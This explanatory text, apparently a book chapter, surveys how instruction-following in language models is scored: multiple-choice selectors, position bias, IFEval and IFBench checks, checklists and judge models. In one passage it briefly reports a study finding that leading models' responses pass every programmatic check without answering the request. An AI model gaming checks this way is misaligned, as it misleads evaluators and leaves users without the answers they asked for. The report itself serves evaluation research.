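GPT-4o lost almost half of its accuracy when the distractors changed, although the responses stayed the same. A selector's accuracy therefore means little unless readers know how the builder chose the wrong options. Two pass rates are comparable only if they come from the same distractors. Reporting the rate for each kind of distractor separately also helps, since a combined rate can hide a complete failure on one kind.

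The gap between GPT-4o's scores probably overstates the true difference, for two reasons. The benchmark's creators used GPT-4o to vet the random and similar distractors. They looked at the questions it got wrong and replaced any distractor that could also have produced the response. This was a sensible way to remove ambiguous questions, but it favoured GPT-4o. The harder version may also contain some questions with two right answers. In the paper's example, "fewer than 2" all-capital words is listed both as a requirement the elephant story meets and as one it breaks. The story contains no such words, so it meets the requirement.

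No one seems to have published IoInst scores for newer models. These models would very likely do better on the hard version because they can work through the requirements one at a time before answering. The 48.7% figure is therefore better evidence of the effect of distractors than of what models can do today.

In a side experiment where all four instructions were wrong, GPT-4o still picked one 97% of the time because the prompt told it to. To detect when no instruction fits, a builder has to add "none of these" as an option, and should include some cases where that is the right answer.

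### When the selector is a prompted language model

Many builders now ask a language model which of four texts best fits an instruction instead of training a selector. The model reads the options as a list, so their order can affect its choice. This can't happen with a selector like DeBERTa when it scores each option separately, as it usually does.

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions. They compared accuracy when the correct answer was always in position A, always in position B, and so on. When the models answered directly, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking the models to think step by step reduced DeepSeek-V4's gap to 1.5 points but made no difference to GPT-5.2's.

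Li and colleagues also found that adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the gap for Qwen3-1.7B to 56.9 points, perhaps because the answers in the examples weren't spread evenly over the four letters. On Chinese questions, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning, so a selector that seems steady in English needs a separate check in any other language.

Exam questions have definite answers, and order seems to matter most when a model is unsure. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment on four commercial models in which position bias was detectable only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Accuracy at picking the best story ending could well fall in that range. Order also affects strong models when the texts are harder to compare. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between an original research design and a version with a planted flaw.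 They often picked the original in one order but not the other, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible biases.

A model has the least information to choose by when the question is missing. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave models the four options from Ukrainian judges' exam questions and hid the question. He ran 400 questions four times, with the right answer in a different position each time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 12% of the time when the answer was in position A and 65% when it was in position D. If a selector favored the last position like this, a proxy that always listed the generated text last would score that text far too high.

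The same experiment gives a neat way to separate habit from recognition. Let *q*ⱼ be how often the model picks position *j*. If it pays no attention to what the options say, its accuracy with the right answer in position *j* is simply *q*ⱼ. It always picks one of the four positions, so

*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃ + *q*₄ = 1

and the average accuracy over the four placements is exactly 25%, however lopsided the habit. Anything above that comes from the content of the options. Sonnet 4.6's four accuracies added up to 1.43, an average of 36%, so it had a strong habit and also recognised some right answers. GPT-5.6 had almost no habit, and its accuracies added up to 2.01.

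Companies also sell ready-made selectors, called *decision models*, which take a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them, including OpenAI's Decisions API. They compared average accuracy over several orderings of the options with worst-case accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right in every ordering tested. On hard knowledge questions, worst-case accuracy was between 13.5% and 64.2% lower than average accuracy, in relative terms.

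The problem grows with the number of options. When OpenAI's selector sorted customer requests, its worst-case accuracy was 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options, but only 44.2% with 151. Part of that drop comes from the measure itself, because with 151 options the selector had to be right in 151 different orders. A four-option proxy is less affected, provided the choices aren't too difficult.

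Liu and colleagues also compared eight remedies. The best, tree attention, lets the model process each option together with the question but not with the other options, so the order of the options has no effect. Tree attention lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points when they applied it to an already trained model, but did not lower it when they trained the model with it.

A small trained selector can also be affected by option order if it reads its options as one list. In *Maya a1* (2026), rotating the options changed one such model's answer on 31.7% of 82 five-option questions, compared with 2.4% for a general-purpose language model. On a simpler three-option task, the trained model changed only 1.9% of its answers.

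### Reading off the answer

The step that turns a prompted model's output into a choice is another source of error. One common method is to pick whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as the first token of its reply. The alternative is to let the model write its reply and then find the chosen option in the text.

The two methods can disagree often. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared them on MMLU questions, prompting the models to reply with a single letter.

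| Model | Methods disagree | Accuracy from first letter | Accuracy from written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

The disagreement arises largely because chat models often don't begin their replies with the option letter. Gemma usually started by repeating the word "Answer:", and a Llama reply might open with "Sure!". The probabilities for the four letters then describe a reply the model wasn't going to give. For the three models with high disagreement, the written answers also changed less when Wang and colleagues reordered the options.

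The difference is clearest when a model refuses to answer. Llama-2-7B refused every one of the 895 questions in a category about moral scenarios, but the first-letter method still returned a choice for each. A selector judging stories about crime or violence could also refuse, and the method would return a similarly meaningless choice. The models in this study are small and old, and newer ones follow a format far more reliably, but it is still worth reading a few dozen raw replies before trusting the extracted letters.

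Written answers can also be hard to score, because a model may refuse, name two options or claim that none is right. The builder has to decide in advance how to count such replies. When the options contain instructions, the model may carry one out instead of choosing. On IoInst with random distractors, Mistral-7B named one of the four instructions only 53% of the time. GPT-4o did so 96% of the time, which suggests that the problem is smaller with stronger models but doesn't disappear.

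### Controls to run before trusting a score

The removal tests are the natural place to start because they need no new data. With the instruction blanked out, a selector should score close to chance on the original human-written options. If it scores much higher, the right options are recognisable without the instruction. If removing the story doesn't change the results, the selector can't be checking for consistency with the story, so that consistency needs a separate test.

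A builder has to repeat these tests for every new selector. Ovcharov used Claude Haiku 4.5 to find and remove exam questions that a model could answer from the options alone. On the 8,128 that remained, Haiku scored 20.4% without the question, which is below chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. So a current model might score higher than the 29.1% that DeBERTa-large got from the options in Possible Stories.

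Rewriting the distractors didn't work either. Accuracy without the question fell to 16.8%, far enough below chance to suggest that the wrong options now looked better than the right ones. In a proxy, that would unfairly lower every model's score. A builder who has a language model rewrite the distractors, for instance to match the style of the texts under test, should repeat the removal test afterwards.

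The next check is to shuffle the options. With four options, rotating the list puts the generated text in each position once, which takes four runs instead of one. The average over the four runs is a fairer score than any single run. The share of texts that pass in all four positions is also worth reporting, because a text that passes in only two provides little evidence. Options can still be recognisable from their content after shuffling, so the removal tests are still needed.

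Neither check can show whether a selector favors machine-written text. In the removal tests on Possible Stories, people wrote all four options, so there was no machine-written option to favor.

The control for this is to add an ending that the same model wrote for a different instruction. In one story, soda comes out of Jan's nose. One question asks what would happen if both girls found the joke funny, and Mistral-7B's ending was "They both laughed heartily, with soda spraying from Jan's nose." The control puts this ending among the options for the other question, about Jan being very self-conscious. It matches the correct ending in author, style and story, but it answers the wrong question.

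Suppose a model's endings pass 89% of the time with their own instructions. If they still pass 70% of the time with the wrong ones, most of the score doesn't come from following instructions. If they pass around 25% of the time with the wrong ones, style probably contributes little. Hida and colleagues didn't report this control, although they had already generated endings for different questions about the same stories. It would also expose a model that writes nearly the same ending every time, because its two pass rates would be almost equal.

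Even for a good selector, the mismatched pass rate won't be zero, even if the builder leaves out questions that share an answer. With the correct ending gone, there may be no option that fits, and the selector may then pick the mismatched ending. The test needs a human-written ending that is equally irrelevant.

Ashida and Sugawara collected 8,885 alternative endings for Possible Stories and used three per story, which leaves almost 5,000 spare human endings. A builder could put one of these in the same slot as a mismatched machine ending, after checking that it doesn't answer the question, and compare the pass rates of the two kinds of ending. If mismatched machine endings passed 45% of the time and spare human endings 25%, the selector would be favoring machine text by 20 percentage points. Repeating the comparison with endings of equal length would show how much of that advantage comes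 from the machine endings' extra words.

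## Scoring with programs and answer keys

A verifier avoids most of the problems with selectors because it never compares a response with other texts, so nobody has to write wrong options or shuffle them. To check the word limit on the caretaker's notice, a program can split the text at the spaces, count the pieces and return true if there are fewer than 50. But the program can still return the wrong result.

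### How Zhou and colleagues made IFEval

The best-known collection of such checks is IFEval, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues with 25 types of constraint. They chose types they thought were easy to check or common in real use. Each type is a template with blanks, such as "answer with at least N words". The types cover length, required or forbidden words, formatting, capital letters, punctuation, and how a response begins and ends.

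Attaching these constraints to requests at random causes problems. One constraint might ask for five paragraphs and another for fewer than 20 words. The constraints would also always have the same wording, so a high score might only show that a model copes with that wording. Zhou and colleagues therefore built their prompts in four steps:

1. They added one to three randomly chosen constraints to each basic request.
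2. They used a language model to find illogical combinations, and removed them.
3. They used a language model again to rephrase each prompt.
4. They read and edited the prompts one by one.

This left 541 prompts, each with settings that tell the program what to look for.

One of their examples is an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". A simple check for this goes as follows:

1. Read the required phrase from the settings.
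2. Remove any blank space from the end of the response.
3. Take as many characters from the end of the response as the phrase contains.
4. Return true if they match the phrase exactly, and false if they don't.

Suppose the model ends its email with `P.S. **I do like the cake**`. The asterisks are Markdown formatting, and chat programs display the words between them in bold, so the reader sees the right sentence. Most people would say the email complies, but the check returns false because the last two characters are asterisks.

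Programs also accept wrong responses. A check that searches the caretaker's notice for the word "Tuesday" will accept "The water will be off on Thursday, not Tuesday". In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found that responses from leading models can pass every check without answering the request.

### Strict and loose scoring

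Zhou and colleagues call the plain check *strict*, and they added a *loose* check to rescue responses like the one about the cake. The loose check can edit a response in three ways. It can remove the asterisks, delete the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:") or delete the last line (often "Hope it helps."). Using or skipping each edit gives 2³ = 8 versions of the response, including the original. If *t*₁ to *t*₈ are the eight ways of editing response *r*, and *c* is the constraint, then

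loose(*r*, *c*) = 1 if strict(*t*ₖ(*r*), *c*) = 1 for at least one *k*, and 0 otherwise

The email now passes, but so do some responses that shouldn't. Suppose the caretaker's notice is 62 words long and its 15-word last line gives the hours. Without that line the notice has 47 words, so it passes the loose check for "under 50 words", even though the residents will get all 62. Zhou and colleagues expected such errors and recommend the loose score only as a complement to the strict one.

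A builder can use different edits for different constraints, because removing asterisks is safe for most checks on wording but deleting lines is risky for any check on length.

### From single constraints to whole prompts

When a prompt has several constraints, there are two natural ways to count successes. *Prompt-level accuracy* is the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint. *Instruction-level accuracy* is the share of all the constraints that the responses meet, whichever prompt they belong to. (The name is confusing because Zhou and colleagues call each constraint an "instruction".) Let *v*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the response to prompt *i* meets constraint *j* and 0 if it doesn't. With *N* prompts and *n*ᵢ constraints in prompt *i*,

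prompt-level accuracy = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Πⱼ *v*ᵢⱼ

instruction-level accuracy = (Σᵢ Σⱼ *v*ᵢⱼ) / (Σᵢ *n*ᵢ)

Each can be strict or loose, so one set of responses produces four scores. These are the original results from 2023:

| Model | Prompt-level, strict | Prompt-level, loose | Instruction-level, strict | Instruction-level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9% | 79.3% | 83.6% | 85.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1% | 47.0% | 55.8% | 59.1% |

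The loose check accepts GPT-4's responses to 13 more prompts than the strict check does. The totals can't show whether the strict check wrongly rejected these responses or the loose check wrongly accepted them, but someone could read all 13 in a few minutes.

Researchers publish different scores. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) gives the two strict scores, and Yoon and colleagues use prompt-level loose accuracy for a similar benchmark. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four scores, which would give GPT-4 81.3%. GPT-4's "IFEval score" could therefore range from 76.9% to 85.4%, and a difference of a few points between two papers may only reflect different ways of counting.

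The gap between prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy widens quickly as constraints are added. Suppose that a prompt has five constraints and that a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all five is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The model's instruction-level accuracy is 90%, but it fully satisfies only 59% of such prompts. With ten constraints, it would satisfy 35%.

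The 59% figure assumes that failures are independent. If all the failures fell on the same responses, 90% of prompts would still pass. If no response failed more than one constraint, the five failure rates of 10% would add up to 50%, and only half the prompts would pass. An instruction-level accuracy of 90% is therefore compatible with any prompt-level accuracy between 50% and 90%.

In practice, failures seem to cluster somewhat within tasks. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on tasks with one, two or three constraints. On average, the models fully passed 33.4% of the tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Instruction-level accuracy stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%, so each constraint was about as hard to meet alongside others as alone. If failures were independent, even 40.1% accuracy would produce full passes on only 16% of tasks with two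 constraints and 6% with three.

Some of that difference comes from averaging over strong and weak models. Xu and colleagues also kept only the tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts, which removed the most awkward combinations. Simple multiplication is still a useful warning about how fast scores fall, but it can't replace counting.

Prompt-level accuracy is the relevant score for someone like the caretaker, who can't put up a notice that breaks even one requirement. Instruction-level accuracy is more useful for finding which constraints a model has trouble with.

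### New constraints in IFBench

By 2025, some models with only two billion parameters were scoring above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 constraint types, and that the models hadn't learned to follow precise instructions in general. There were good grounds for this suspicion, since the developers of Nemotron-4 340B, for example, had described creating training data from IFEval's constraint types.

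Pyatkin and colleagues responded with IFBench, which has 58 new types of constraint and 300 prompts. They collected ideas from people who use language models and added some of their own, keeping those that a Python function could check. One constraint requires two statements for every question. Others require a keyword at an exact position or a set number of repetitions. The requests come from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use, and annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. In another version, the model is given an ordinary answer and must rewrite it to meet the constraint.

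When IFBench came out, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it, far below their IFEval scores. Pyatkin and colleagues took this gap as evidence of overfitting to IFEval, but overfitting can't explain all of it, because they deliberately included difficult constraints in IFBench. Even a model that had never been trained on anything like IFEval would probably follow "use at least 400 words" more reliably than an instruction to keep a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.

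One of their training experiments is better evidence. They trained a model on IFEval's constraint types but with numbers outside the test's range, such as sentence limits of 20 to 40 where the test uses 1 to 20. This model consistently scored lower on IFEval than models whose training included the test's range. A model can therefore learn to handle the numbers it trained on without fully learning the constraint.

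### Whether the scores still separate models

IFEval is now nearly useless for comparing the best models, whose scores Xu and colleagues describe as near perfect. GPT-5, which is no longer new, scored 95.9%, so it failed about 22 of the 541 prompts. Some of those failures could be checker errors.

IFBench scores have risen quickly too. On Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, Grok 4.3 was first in November 2026 with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The gap of 0.4 points is about one prompt out of 300, and the standard error of a single score at this level is about two points, so the gap is too small to rank the top three reliably. IFBench still separates models whose scores are further apart, and Yoon and colleagues found substantial differences even among leading models.

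Combining constraints spreads the scores out again. Xu and colleagues placed IFBench's constraints at different points in conversations of four to ten user turns and checked only the last response. Models fully passed 25.1% of the tasks on average, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4%. Neither the length of the conversation nor how early a constraint appeared made a detectable difference, so the failures weren't simply a matter of losing track of earlier instructions.

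Two details of the set-up affect the ranking. First, the commercial models could reason before answering, but most of the downloadable ones could not. When Xu and colleagues turned reasoning on for Qwen3.5 27B, its score rose from 22.3% to 37.6%. Second, they counted empty responses as failures. Nearly all the empty responses came from the five commercial models, partly because the providers' filters blocked some prompts. About 4% of those models' responses were empty.

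*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on writing documents under constraints, using both programmatic checks and a judge model's verdicts, and found large differences among them. When each constraint applied to one section of a document, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1. When every constraint applied to the whole document, as in IFEval and IFBench, Kimi K3 led with 0.84, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.65.

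It's unclear what the second set of scores measures. The much weaker GPT-5 nano also scored 0.71, above Claude Fable 5, and the judge model's judgments agreed only moderately with those of human annotators. The scores may therefore separate models clearly but rank them in the wrong order.

### Ten versions of the same prompt

A benchmark with fixed prompts can't show whether a model would cope with slightly different ones. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, studied this with IFEval++, which has ten closely related versions of each IFEval prompt. They had a language model alter the prompts in three ways. For a prompt asking for a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words, the changes were:

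- *Rephrasing:* the same request in different words.
- *An extra constraint:* the post must also be plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The program still checks only the word count.
- *A changed setting:* the post must have around 450 words. The program's settings change to match.

(If a constraint had no setting to change, they changed the task around it.)

A model succeeds on a group of *k* versions only if it passes all of them. If *y*ⱼ is its response to version *j*, the score for one group is

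reliable@*k* = 𝟙[Σⱼ pass(*y*ⱼ) = *k*]

and a model's overall score is the average over the 541 groups. With *k* = 1, this is ordinary accuracy on the original prompts.

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, and GPT-5 was the most reliable. Its score fell by 18.3% in relative terms, from 95.9% on the original prompts to about 78% on groups of ten. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell by 54.7%, and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B had the largest drop, 61.8%. Some models also changed rank. Gemma 3 27B rose from 17th on IFEval to 7th on IFEval++.

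Much of each drop comes from requiring a model to pass all ten versions, so the drops alone don't prove that models are sensitive to small changes in wording. A model that passed each version 95.9% of the time, with independent failures, would pass all ten only 0.959¹⁰ ≈ 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, so its failures were concentrated in certain groups. A model's answers also vary when the prompt stays the same. To isolate the effect of the wording changes, one would run the original prompt ten times, count how often all ten responses pass, and compare that with reliable@10.

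The new ranking is more informative than the drops because this arithmetic applies to every model. But many models score within a few points of one another on IFEval, so a small difference in score may be enough to move a model up ten places.

A smaller experiment by Dong and colleagues gives more direct evidence of sensitivity. They gave Qwen3-8B 48 prompts with a word limit and varied the limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many responses fail. Difficulty doesn't explain these failures, because any text that fits within 600 words also fits within 610. Some of them may be due to chance.

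Faulty prompts matter more under this kind of scoring, because one bad version out of ten fails the whole group. If 1% of versions were impossible to satisfy and they were scattered at random, even a perfect model would fail almost 10% of the groups. Dong and colleagues screened the altered prompts with GPT-5-mini, giving it the code of the checks so it could spot mismatches. It caught 898 of 900 deliberately flawed prompts, but they had refined its instructions on those same 900.

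### Answer keys and unusual instructions

A failed check doesn't show whether the model couldn't do the task or could do it but didn't follow the user's instruction. Researchers can separate the two by using questions with known answers and asking the model each one twice, once with the normal instruction and once with an unusual one.

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, did this with five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters.

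| Task | Normal instruction | Unusual instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Pick the correct option | Pick an incorrect option |
| Positive or negative text | Name the sentiment | Name the opposite sentiment |
| Arithmetic problems | Give the answer | Give twice the answer |

They compared both responses with the original answer key. Under the unusual instruction, a response that matches the key is a failure to comply. Their *instruction-following failure rate* counts only the questions that the model can answer:

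failure rate = (questions where both responses match the key) / (questions where the normal response matches the key)

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. When told to pick a wrong option, it still picks the right one for 60 of those 80, so its failure rate is 75%. The other 20 questions don't count, because a model that doesn't know the right answer can avoid it by accident.

On a set of school reading questions, the failure rate was 96% for the smallest model and 4% for the largest. The smallest model nearly always gave the right answer when told to give a wrong one. The rate also fell steeply with model size on most of the other datasets. The exception was MultiArith, a set of 180 arithmetic problems. The largest model solved 97% of them but failed to double the answer as instructed more often than the next largest did. The smallest model solved only about 16 of these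 problems, so its failure rate there is very uncertain.

A low failure rate doesn't prove that a model complied. If the correct answer is 12 and the model is told to double it and return 24, a response of 17 counts as a success because only 12 counts as a failure. Comparing the response with the doubled answer would fix this. Sentiment tasks don't have this problem because the only alternative to the true label is its opposite.

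Farajidizaji and Raina read the multiple-choice answers with the first-letter method, which can give a different answer from the one the model writes. This could also have affected their results.

An earlier benchmark has a more detailed answer key. Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *KCIF*, worked out the exact text that a compliant model should produce, along with many of the wrong texts it might produce. Suppose the correct option is B, "copper", one of the wrong options is "iron", and the instruction is to print the correct answer in capitals. The responses would then count as follows:

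| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| COPPER | Correct |
| copper, or B | Failure to follow the instruction |
| IRON | Lack of knowledge |
| iron | Both |

Murthy and colleagues could classify about 80% of errors this way, without a judge model. They tested models from 2024 with 13 types of instruction. GPT-4o chose the correct letter for 81% of questions, but its accuracy fell by a relative 36% when it also had to change the answer in some way. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the drop was 90.5%.

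A third possible cause of some of these failures is that the model can't carry out the change. One instruction asks for the answer spelled backwards. Language models read text in chunks that often contain several letters, so a model may know that the answer is copper but make a mistake when it tries to reverse the word. Giving the model the word and asking only for the reversal would show how often this happens.

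KCIF also includes instructions that should have no effect. For example, the instruction may be to add one to the answer if it's a number and otherwise leave it unchanged, when the correct answer is "none of these". These instructions still lowered accuracy by a further 5% to 30%.

Some large models still have trouble with unusual instructions, though the results for Qwen3.5 might suggest otherwise. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) includes questions that ask for deliberately wrong answers. On the English ones, o3-mini scored 94%, GPT-4.1 scored 31% and the very large DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0%. Judge models scored the answers, but their errors are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

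The problem seems milder in newer models but hasn't gone away. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 models as coding agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All 12 followed rules less often when the rules went against their default behavior. Their overall scores were 3.6 to 7.4 points higher than their scores on those rules. A benchmark made up mainly of instructions to do what a model would do anyway will therefore overstate how well the model follows instructions.

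### Errors in hand-written and model-written checks

Even published checks can reject ordinary, compliant answers. Xu and colleagues left out four of IFBench's 58 constraint types because they couldn't combine them with free-form topics or other constraints. One asks for bullet points with sub-points, but its program fails any response with an asterisk outside a bullet marker, even if the asterisk only marks a word in bold. Another requires a set percentage of the response's three-character sequences to match the request, within two percentage points, and the result depends mostly on the response's length. Developers also revise their checks. One update affected three tasks in ComplexIF, so anyone publishing a score should state the version of the code.

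Writing a check for every new constraint takes time, and language models can write code. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, developed a way for a model to write checks and then improve them using their mistakes:

1. The model receives a description of the task and a set of responses with pass or fail labels, and writes several sets of Python checks.
2. The system runs the checks and collects their false accepts and false rejects.
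3. The model reads examples of both and looks for loopholes and for rules that are too strict.
4. It writes up to three revised sets, and the process repeats for 20 rounds.

At the end, the system keeps the set that best matches the labels, and prefers the smaller one if two are tied. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured the match with the F1 score, which falls with both kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × correct accepts / (2 × correct accepts + false accepts + false rejects)

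They tried the method on four benchmarks. These are the F1 scores, in percent, for IFBench:

| Model writing the checks | First draft | After revision | After revision, on a different model's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.5 | 59.1 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41.1 | 51.7 | 41.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5 | 42.6 | 37.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 25.7 | 39.5 | 41.5 |

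The models' first drafts of the checking programs were poor. For comparison, a program that accepted every response would have an F1 score of 50% if a third of the responses complied. Revision improved every model's programs, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro's became reasonably accurate.

These scores probably understate how well models write checks. Each final set had only one to six functions to cover a benchmark with 58 types of constraint. A builder usually needs one check for one known constraint, which should be much easier.

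In other respects, the scores overstate how well the checks work. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka chose the final checks using the same labelled responses they used for the "after revision" scores. The last column uses another model's responses to the same prompts, so it doesn't show how the checks would do on new prompts. The labels also came from IFBench's programs, so if an official check wrongly rejects bold text, a model-written check has to make the same mistake to get full marks.

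Labels from people would avoid that last problem. A builder can also test any check before using it by running it on a dozen responses with known verdicts. For the caretaker's word limit, these could include notices of 49 and 50 words, one with an introductory line, one with the hours written as "9–12", and one in bold.

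## Scoring with judge models, checklists and trained raters

Evaluators can use judge models to try to assess what programs can't check, such as whether the caretaker's notice is friendly. Giving the judge model a checklist can also show which requirement a response failed.

### From an instruction to a checklist

InFoBench is a good example of how to write a checklist. Qin and colleagues had an expert write each instruction and split it into yes-or-no questions. A second expert checked the questions, and the two kept working until both found them clear and impossible to split further. One instruction is to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews, half of them positive, followed by a two-sentence summary. Its checklist has eight questions, and the answer to the one about review length is "no" if even one review has two sentences.

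The caretaker's instruction splits into five questions:

1. Does the notice tell residents that the water will be off?
2. Does it give Tuesday as the day?
3. Does it give nine until noon as the hours?
4. Is it under 50 words long?
5. Is it friendly?

A language model can write the first draft of a checklist, but people should revise it. The annotation guideline in *IF-RewardBench* (2026) has three rules for checklists. Every item must come from the instruction or the conversation around it. The list must not leave out, repeat or invent constraints. Each item must cover one constraint and make sense without the other items, which matters if the judge sees only one at a time.

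Models trained to write checklists do fairly well. *IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu et al., 2025) reports that 97.5% of 1,000 inspected checklists from its generator were entirely correct. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li et al., 2025) reports an F1 score of 0.79 when comparing generated checklists with expert-written ones for the same prompts. The second test is harsher because two good checklists can divide the same instruction differently. But some of the mismatches are probably real omissions, and a response can break a requirement missing from the checklist without losing points.

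### Adding up the answers

InFoBench measures the share of all requirements that the responses meet, the same calculation as IFEval's instruction-level accuracy. The stricter alternative, which corresponds to IFEval's prompt-level accuracy, passes a response only if it meets every requirement.

Suppose one notice meets four of the five requirements but leaves out the hours. Another reads "Water off Thursday", which is short and mentions the water but has the wrong day, no hours and no warmth. Scoring by the share of requirements met gives the first notice 80% and the second 40%, while all-or-nothing scoring ranks them equal because both fail.

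For a single instruction, the two measures can disagree only in this way, with one of them giving a tie. Over several instructions they can put two models in opposite orders:

| | First notice | Second notice | Share met | Full passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 60% | 50% |
| Model B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0% |

Model B looks better by the share, but only Model A has produced a notice that the caretaker can put up.

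The share of items passed also depends on how finely the checklist divides the instruction. If it combined the day and the hours into one item, a notice with neither would score 75% instead of 60%. Requiring every item to pass avoids this problem, since the notice fails either way, but it is more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge correctly accepts each met requirement 95% of the time, independently, a perfect notice passes all five checks only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time.

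Some measures fall between these. *CFBench* (2024) averages the share of requirements met in each instruction, so an instruction with many requirements doesn't count for more than one with few. It also has a score that treats primary and secondary requirements differently. A response must meet all the primary ones. If it also meets a share *A* of the secondary ones, it scores 0.5 + 0.5*A*, and a score above 0.8 counts as satisfying the user. A response can therefore miss one of three secondary requirements, but not one of two. *TOWER* (2024) has GPT-4-Turbo arrange InFoBench's requirements in a tree and uses the tree to weight them. Both methods need a person or a model to decide which requirements matter most to the user.

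### How other benchmarks vary the method

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a plain request and adds one constraint at a time, up to five. "Recommend 5 films" becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films from before 1990. Programs score the tasks with definite answers, such as extracting names from a document. For open-ended tasks, GPT-4 reads every version of the instruction in order, instead of a written checklist. It identifies what each step added and judges, yes or no, whether the response satisfies each addition.

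Jiang and colleagues also count how many levels in a row a model satisfies, starting from the first. A model that passes levels 1, 2, 4 and 5 but fails level 3 scores 2. GPT-4 averaged 3.3. This measure ignores any success after the first failure, and such successes were common. GPT-4's failures at one level carried over to later levels only 42% of the time. The score is therefore an unreliable estimate of how many constraints a model can handle.

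*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (2024) introduced ComplexBench, where requirements can depend on one another. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) explains that a response that fails one requirement in ComplexBench automatically fails every requirement that depends on it. By that rule, a response to the hotel instruction that left out the summary would fail three of the eight questions, because two others are about the summary's length and content. The omission would carry a larger penalty simply because more of the checklist is about the summary.

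AdvancedIF, a benchmark by He and colleagues, extends the method to long conversations. It has 1,645 dialogues, and experts wrote both the prompts and the checklists, which average between six and ten items. Some requirements come from earlier turns or from the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. The model o3-mini judges each item, and a response counts as a success only if it passes all of them. GPT-5 scored highest in the original tests, with 77.9%. The experts kept only prompts that had made a model fail, so this score doesn't measure how often GPT-5 fails ordinary requests.

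| Benchmark | Who checks the requirements | Main way of adding up |
|---|---|---|
| InFoBench | A judge model | Share met |
| FollowBench | Programs for closed tasks, a judge model for open ones | Share met, full passes, levels in a row |
| ComplexBench | A judge model with help from rules | Share met, with dependent failures |
| AdvancedIF | A judge model | Full passes |

Two of the four rely on a judge model even for word counts, which is hard to justify when a few lines of code would do. Some constraints need both a judge model and code. For "each title must be 8 characters long", a program can count the characters but may not be able to identify which parts of the response are titles. Wen and colleagues had one language model pick out the relevant text, a Python script measure it, and another model revise its verdict using the measurement. They did this to prepare training data for their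 own judge, and leaving the step out lowered that judge's F1 scores by 0.03 to 0.07 on four test sets.

### One verdict or many

A judge can also give one overall score, or choose the better of two responses. Qin and colleagues had three experts evaluate responses to 50 instructions, using both checklists and overall scores from 1 to 5. The experts' agreement about which of two responses was better, measured with Fleiss' kappa, was 0.53 with checklists and 0.28 with overall scores. The experts always gave the overall scores first, so they knew the responses better by the time they used the checklists. That may explain some of the gap, though probably not all of it.

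Jiang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with GPT-4 as the judge. On 100 responses, its verdicts on separate constraints matched the experts' majority 88% of the time. When it instead gave an overall score out of ten, with anything above five counted as a pass, the match was 67%. But the prompt for the overall score was about quality in general, and no one had tuned the cut-off of five. Agreement would probably have been higher with a prompt for scoring compliance alone.

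A judge that chooses between two responses doesn't need a cut-off and can detect small differences that a yes-or-no verdict would hide. But it has to pick one even if neither response complies. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from 45 pairings for ten models to 190 for twenty. Separate verdicts are better for estimating how often a model complies, while pairwise choices make more sense when someone only needs the better of two drafts.

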